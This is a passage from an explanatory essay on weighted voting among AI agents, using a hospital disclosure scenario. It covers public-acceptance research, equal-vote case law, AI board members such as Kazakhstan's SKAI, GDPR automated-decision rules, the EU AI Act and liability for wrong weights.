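For rules that cover a whole ward, it seems best to give the people affected an equal vote on the weights, and to have those weights expire after a fixed time. Those who lose will live under weights they opposed, but they will have had the same say as everyone else and will be able to vote again when the weights expire.

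### Whether people accept unequal votes

There is little direct evidence on whether people see unequal votes as legitimate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research in the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere, which found that fairer voting methods represented voters better and had stronger legitimacy. But that research compared voting methods and doesn't show how people react when some voters have more power than others.

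Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested this more directly in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), with 114 US residents on a platform called Inclusive.AI. OpenAI supported the research with a grant. Participants considered GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with an AI system and then with one another, and had 48 hours to vote on how such models should change. They could keep the current model, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

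The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four voting systems. In two of them, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the participants got 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. They paired each distribution with two ways of counting the tokens. Under weighted voting, people divided their tokens among the options and each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens, so four tokens gave two votes.

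Quadratic voting makes the 20/80 split much less unequal. Each favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, but only four times as many votes if everyone puts all their tokens on one option. The favoured fifth then has 50% of the votes instead of 80%.

| Voting method | Voting power | Participants | Average rating of the voting process (1 to 5) | Average share of tokens for "more specific facts" |
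|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Equal | 29 | 3.89 | 43% |
| Quadratic | 20/80 | 30 | 4.17 | 33% |
| Weighted | Equal | 27 | 3.96 | 39% |
| Weighted | 20/80 | 28 | 3.93 | 40% |

Participants were fairly satisfied with all four systems and gave the highest average rating to an unequal one. But they rated political equality 0.81 points higher when everyone had the same voting power. They also worried less about unexpected outcomes when power was equal (by 0.40 points) and when voting was quadratic (by 0.48 points). In a further analysis, combining equal power with quadratic voting had an effect 1.15 points larger than the sum of their separate effects, which implies that neither did much without the other.

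The item about outcomes is hard to interpret. As worded in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, it asked participants to rate whether the distribution of voting power "can result in unexpected outcomes". Whether an outcome is unexpected is a separate question from whether it is unfair.

"More specific facts" was the most popular option in all four groups. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early adopters influenced the outcomes in the 20/80 groups, where the gap between user feedback and emotion analysis was narrower. But their averages count each participant's choices once, however many tokens that person had, so the averages can't show the effect of the extra tokens. With fewer than 31 people in each group, the narrower gap could easily be due to chance. They also say that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person,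 one vote would have, but none of the four groups used one person, one vote.

The ratings may also hide disagreement within the unequal groups, because the averages combine participants who received extra tokens with those who didn't. Participants weren't told which system they were in, so some may not have realised how unequal it was. The extra tokens were also unrelated to competence, so the study can't show whether people would accept giving better judges a larger say. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote. Patients might be much less tolerant of unequal power if the vote were about their own diagnosis and the hospital were certain to act on it.

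## Law: when an unequally weighted machine vote can bind

No general law governs whether AI agents may have unequal votes. The legal effect of a vote depends on what an organisation does with the result. If the hospital's agents only advise a doctor who then decides, their vote has no legal force of its own. The hospital can weight it however it likes, though it may be liable if it relies carelessly on bad advice. If the vote settles an organisation's own business, such as how a company invests its money, company law and the company's charter determine whether the vote counts. If it settles what happens to a particular person, data protection law may also apply, and administrative law may apply if a public body makes the decision.

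A vote also can't give an organisation a power it didn't already have. Under American health privacy rules, for example, a hospital generally may not discuss a diagnosis with relatives if the patient is able to decide and objects. If the five agents voted to tell the family, the hospital would still have no right to do it, however their votes were weighted. The vote matters more where the law leaves the hospital a choice, as it may when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions.

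### Equal votes in public elections

The best-known legal rule of equal votes comes from the United States. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), decided on the same day as the Colorado case, the Supreme Court required state legislative districts to have substantially equal populations. The Court wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres." Later cases extended the rule to local government, so whenever a state or local government holds a popular election to choose people to perform governmental functions, every qualified voter must have an equal opportunity to take part.

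The Court has allowed exceptions for a few bodies with narrow tasks. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), it upheld a Californian water district's rule that only landowners could vote, with votes weighted by the value of their land. It reasoned that the district had a limited purpose and mainly affected landowners, who also paid for it. In *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court narrowly upheld votes by acreage in an Arizona district that also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. These exceptions resemble Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to weight votes by stakes, although land ownership is a crude measure of stakes. Neither case supports giving some citizens extra votes because they know more.

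The U.S. Supreme Court directly considered a weighted vote in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). New York's Board of Estimate had three members elected by the whole city, with two votes each, and five borough presidents, with one vote each. The board controlled land use and city contracts, and shared control of a budget of more than $25 billion. Residents of Brooklyn, the most populous borough, complained that their president had no more votes than the president of Staten Island, which had far fewer people.

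The city defended the board with the Banzhaf measure, which counts how often a member's vote decides the outcome. Each citywide member had 18.8% of the power and each borough president 8.7%. The city then divided each member's power by the square root of the population they represented, much as Penrose had suggested. It found that voters' power deviated from equality by at most 30.8% on matters other than the budget. The Court instead compared the number of people per representative, adjusting for the citywide members, found a deviation of 78%, and held the board unconstitutional.

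The Court thought the Banzhaf measure unrealistic because it ignores party loyalty, race and past voting. Gelman and colleagues later tested a similar objection on election results. The Court also described the right to vote as "a value in itself". A citizen whose district has one representative is worse off than a citizen whose equally large district has two, even if neither is ever likely to decide an election.

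The board was unlawful because boroughs of very different sizes had equal representation, not because its members had unequal votes. The constitutional right belongs to the citizens, and the votes on the board mattered because its members represented them. An AI agent is not a citizen or a qualified voter, so a weight of 0.405 against another agent's 2.197 deprives it of nothing that the Constitution protects. Nor does anyone elect the hospital's agents. The rule might become relevant if a city replaced its elected board with agents that represented different districts. Residents could then object that log-odds weights gave some districts more say because those districts had better software.

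### Unequal votes in companies

Unequal votes are normal among shareholders. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, available in translation on Adilet, the state's legal database, generally gives each share one vote. A person with a million shares can therefore outvote thousands of small shareholders on a merger. But everyone entitled to vote has a single vote on the meeting's procedure, so the largest shareholder can't use those shares to control how the meeting runs.

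An AI system could help a shareholder vote, but the number of votes would still depend on the shares, not on the system's competence. Under the Kazakh law, an absentee ballot is invalid unless the shareholder or a representative signs it.

Directors are different, because company laws usually require people to do the job.

| Law | Who can be a director |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, joint-stock companies | Individuals only, and they may not transfer their functions to others |
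| Delaware, corporations | Natural persons only |
| Germany, stock corporations | Natural persons with full legal capacity, on both the management and supervisory boards |
| United Kingdom, companies | At least one natural person, but another company may hold a further seat |

Whether directors can have unequal votes and whether a machine can vote are separate legal questions. Delaware law lets a corporation's certificate give some directors more votes than others, but requires every director to be human. British law is more flexible about who can be a director, but still excludes software, which is not a legal person. A company that runs an AI system could in principle become a director and follow the system's advice, but the company would hold the seat and bear its duties.

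### Kazakhstan's AI board member

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appears to have crossed this line. In *First in the Region* (2025), it announced a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights, called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). According to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), SKAI can vote on the fund's strategic and financial decisions.

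The fund treats SKAI as a real member of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI was elected on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven remaining board meetings that year. But official descriptions of its role vary. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of the board's eight members but not as one of its four independent directors, although the announcement had called it independent. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft document for a share listing in Hong Kong, describes it as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

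The lawyer Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, explains why the AI's status on the board is doubtful. The company law allows only natural persons on a board, and it applies to the fund unless the special law on the fund provides otherwise. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that, under the special law, its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov objects that this does not settle who is eligible to be a director. That seems right, since a rule about who may appoint judges would not settle who can be a judge either.

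SKAI also has trouble performing a director's duties by itself. A director must not delegate, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation in meetings. Somebody may have to sign SKAI's ballot if the board votes by post, which matters in practice because it held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote.

SKAI can't carry a decision alone, but its vote can settle a close one because the board decides by simple majority. A media analyst told the news agency Fergana that SKAI doesn't have a decisive vote, yet it would have one if six of the seven human members attended and split three to three. If a court later rejected SKAI's membership, a proposal that passed this way would have only three valid votes out of six, which is not a majority. If five of the six had supported the proposal, it would keep its majority without SKAI, though there might still be a dispute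 about procedure.

Few people can bring such a case. According to Ospanov, a director may challenge an improper decision if they voted against it or took no part, and a shareholder may do so if it harmed them or the company. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Ospanov therefore advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision.

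International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi took a safer approach and made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer that analyses discussions and offers recommendations but has no vote. Directors get much the same help without raising the legal question of whether software can be a director. They must still use their own judgment, because a board that agreed always to follow the observer would be handing over its functions.

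### When a score counts as a decision

For decisions about individuals, the most important rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A vote among five agents is still solely automated, even if the agents check one another, because none of them is a person.

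The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the machine's result. The leading case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the practices of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers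 made the actual decisions.

The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that a score which plays "a determining role" is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation if it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

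If a doctor must approve each decision by the hospital's agents but approves 99 out of 100 without opening the patient's file, the panel's vote is probably the real decision. The judgment sets no threshold percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it depends on a finding of fact about how strongly the banks relied on the score. A court would presumably examine how the doctors behave in practice, whatever the hospital's policy says.

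If the panel is very accurate, even conscientious doctors may approve nearly everything. Overruling the panel at random would make the approval rate look better but lead to worse decisions. It would help more if doctors read the file, looked for facts the agents had missed and recorded a separate reason for each decision.

### An agent whose weight settles the vote

The SCHUFA judgment may also apply to a single agent on a panel. If an outside company supplies an agent with more than half the voting weight, the other agents can't change the result. That agent's vote plays the determining role, even if the hospital describes the decision as collective.

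Smaller weights are harder to judge. With log-odds weights, each of the hospital's stronger agents has 39% of the total weight and is on the winning side in 91% of cases, in large part because the agents tend to agree. Changing its vote would change the result in only 38% of cases. The court didn't specify in its judgment which of these figures matters. The 38% figure seems the best guide, because an agent that agrees with a result hasn't necessarily determined it.

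The hospital is still the obvious party to hold responsible, since it chose the agents and acts on their vote. If a vendor only runs an agent on the hospital's instructions, the hospital will usually have the main duties under the GDPR. A vendor that scores patients for its own purposes and sells the scores to hospitals is in a position more like SCHUFA's.

Even when one of Article 22's three exceptions applies, a solely automated decision may be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require safeguards. A patient who has asked the hospital to keep a diagnosis private is unlikely to have consented to letting five agents reveal it.

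A hospital could reduce the problem by making the agents' vote binding only when it keeps the diagnosis private or refers the case to a doctor. The agents would have no power to disclose anything, because telling the family would almost certainly affect the patient significantly, whereas silence leaves the patient's privacy as it was.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the system used the person's data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides what the person may see. A vendor therefore can't simply refuse to discuss the weights, as SCHUFA did.

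### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but most of those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Under the new dates in Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Designers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

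For effective oversight of a weighted vote, a doctor should see each vote, its weight and the reasons for it, and should be able to stop the hospital from acting on the result. An "approve" button next to "silence: 78%" isn't enough, because the doctor can't tell whether four agents agreed or two agents outweighed three.

The hospital's panel may not be high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers matters such as access to public healthcare and the triage of emergency patients, and an agent that makes diagnoses may be a medical device under Annex I. Deciding whether to talk to a family doesn't obviously fit either description. The GDPR, which already applies, may therefore matter more for this panel than the AI Act.

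The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role an Annex III system played in a decision that they think has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 86*, reproduced at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including those that classify systems as high-risk, don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. It is therefore unclear how much people can use the right before then.

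### Scores for agents and scores for people

The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers scoring people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in an unrelated context. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31* is concerned with scores for natural persons and groups of them, so giving an AI agent a reliability score of 0.6 and a small vote is not social scoring.

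The hospital would be at greater legal risk if it scored the people the agents represent. Suppose it gave the husband's agent less weight because he had missed payments, argued with staff on another ward and posted angry messages online. That would use his behaviour elsewhere to reduce his say in a medical matter, which is close to what the ban covers. Estimating how much this decision affects him seems much less problematic. It may still require a lot of personal information, and the hospital would need a legal basis for using it.

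### Public bodies and their reasons

Public bodies face further limits because their powers come from the law. If a statute gives a decision to a particular official, the official usually can't delegate it without legal authority. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

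A machine could therefore calculate a fixed fee, but deciding whether to break a patient's confidence plainly requires judgment. The German rule covers formal decisions, such as refusing a permit, and might not cover a conversation between a public hospital and a patient's family. Its limit is still sensible, because weighted votes are most useful when competent judges disagree, which is often on questions that call for judgment.

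An official can also give power away without meaning to. Deciding how much worse a wrongful disclosure is than a wrongful silence is a policy choice, because the quota depends on it. If a public hospital accepts the default setting in a vendor's software, the vendor has made that choice, even if a public employee signs every decision.

German law also requires authorities to give reasons for written decisions. The reasons for a discretionary decision normally include the considerations behind it. Stating only that the total was 4.394 to 1.216 wouldn't meet that standard, because it leaves out the patient's circumstances. An official also can't simply copy the agents' reasons if they conflict.

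A machine's output may also fail to bind the authority. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer paid the amount stated in a computer-generated letter, believing that this cleared the debt. The tax office later demanded interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. On that reasoning, if an automated vote led to a letter promising a patient silence, the law might not recognise the promise. That would be bad for a patient who had relied on the letter, so a statute that authorises automated decisions should say that they bind the body that issues them.

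### Who answers for a wrong weight

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in an essay on multi-agent systems. If the hospital's panel wrongly reveals a diagnosis, neither the hospital nor a vendor can use this defence.

The vendors can still blame each other, and the statute leaves room for arguments about causation. Suppose all five agents wrongly vote to tell the family. If any one of them had voted for silence, the family would still have learned the diagnosis, so each vendor can truthfully say that its agent's vote made no difference. Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down. They often hold both fire-setters liable, since otherwise nobody would be, and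 they could treat the vendors the same way.

A wrong weight is easier to trace because the hospital can count the same votes again. Suppose it mistakenly scored a 0.6 agent at 0.99. That agent and one other weaker agent vote to tell the family, while the two stronger agents and the remaining weaker one vote for silence. Telling wins by 5.00 to 4.80. With the correct weight, it would have lost by 0.81 to 4.80, so the mistake caused the disclosure. If telling would have won with the correct weight too, the mistake would have done no harm in this case.

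No special rule says who must pay for such a mistake. Ordinary principles of negligence, contract and product liability suggest answers along these lines:

| Source of the mistake | Who probably answers for it |
|---|---|
| The hospital tested the agent on too few questions, or on unsuitable ones | The hospital |
| The vendor gave a false accuracy figure | The vendor, and perhaps the hospital if it should have checked |
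| The vendor changed the agent after the test | The vendor if it kept the change secret, or the hospital if it knew and kept the old weight |
| A program learned the weights from the agents' ratings of one another | The hospital for choosing the method, and the developer if the program was defective |

Dividing the damages in proportion to the agents' weights would be unfair, because a high weight usually reflects a good record. The vendor of a 0.9 agent would pay 5.4 times as much as the vendor of a 0.6 agent for the same mistake, although it had sold the hospital a better product. It seems more sensible to hold whoever set the weights liable first, since that party was best placed to test them, and to let it recover money from a vendor that misled it.

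A new EU directive on product liability may soon give European claimants another route. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence, which would help a patient who did not know the votes were weighted.

### Tracing a vote through several companies

Srinivasan focuses mainly on a harder case, in which one company's agent passes a task to another company's agent, which passes part of it to a third. No person chose that combination, and the organisation that started the task may not know which agents took part. Anyone harmed may be unable to prove which agent caused the harm. AB 316 bars each company from blaming the AI, but doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among the companies.

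Srinivasan proposes three remedies. Regulators should require a log of every handover between agents, showing the instructions and the output. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Legislators should decide how developers share liability, for example by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

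The hospital is better placed, because it chose its five agents and one program counts all the votes. It could lose that advantage if an agent consults other systems before voting. Suppose three agents from different vendors all send the patient's file to the same outside service and repeat its answer. Their votes would reflect a single judgment, even though the log would list them separately. The hospital should therefore require each vendor to disclose which other systems its agent uses, so that liability can be assigned and the weights set correctly.

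Identity also matters when an agent's voting weight depends on its track record. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, warn that an agent could keep its abilities while shedding the liabilities and bad reputation attached to its old identity. They suggest non-transferable credentials and compare this with maritime law, which has long allowed claims against a ship itself when its owners were far away or unknown.

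The comparison with a ship is limited because a court can seize and sell a ship, but an AI agent may own nothing to seize. Chaffer and colleagues also mention human or institutional representatives who bear the remaining responsibility. For a panel of five, naming such a representative seems more useful than giving the agents legal personality. The hospital could name the manager who approves the weights and make sure its insurance covers mistakes in them.

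### What the hospital should record

Company law already has rules for recording votes that don't count equally. Under Kazakh law, a counting commission signs a record of each shareholder vote and notes any shareholder's special opinion. The minutes include the voting procedure and the results on every question. The company keeps all ballots, even invalid ones. Anyone who refuses to sign the minutes must explain why in writing.

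A hospital that uses a weighted panel needs a similar file for each decision. It should contain:

- the weight of every agent, the quota, and the exact version of each agent that voted;
- the source of each weight, including the test questions, the score, the date and the name of the person who approved it;
- each agent's private vote and its reasons, and any later change after discussion;
- the margin, together with the result under equal votes and the result without each agent in turn;
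- the name of the doctor who reviewed the vote, what the doctor read, and why the doctor accepted or rejected the result;
- the time at which the hospital informed the patient, and how the patient could appeal.

In the original hospital vote, silence wins only because of the weights, so anyone who wants to contest the result should look first at how the hospital obtained them. If silence had also won with equal votes, arguing about the weights would probably be a waste of time.

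These records would contain the diagnosis. The GDPR requires the hospital to collect only the personal data it needs, protect that data and delete it once it is no longer needed. The patient should have access to the file, but the family shouldn't be able to learn the diagnosis by asking how the agents voted.

An appeal should go to a doctor or a committee that didn't set the weights and has the power to reverse the decision. Running the same five agents again would mostly repeat the same errors. Unless someone is in immediate danger, the hospital should tell the patient about a vote for disclosure, wait long enough for an objection, and say nothing to the family until a person has decided any appeal.
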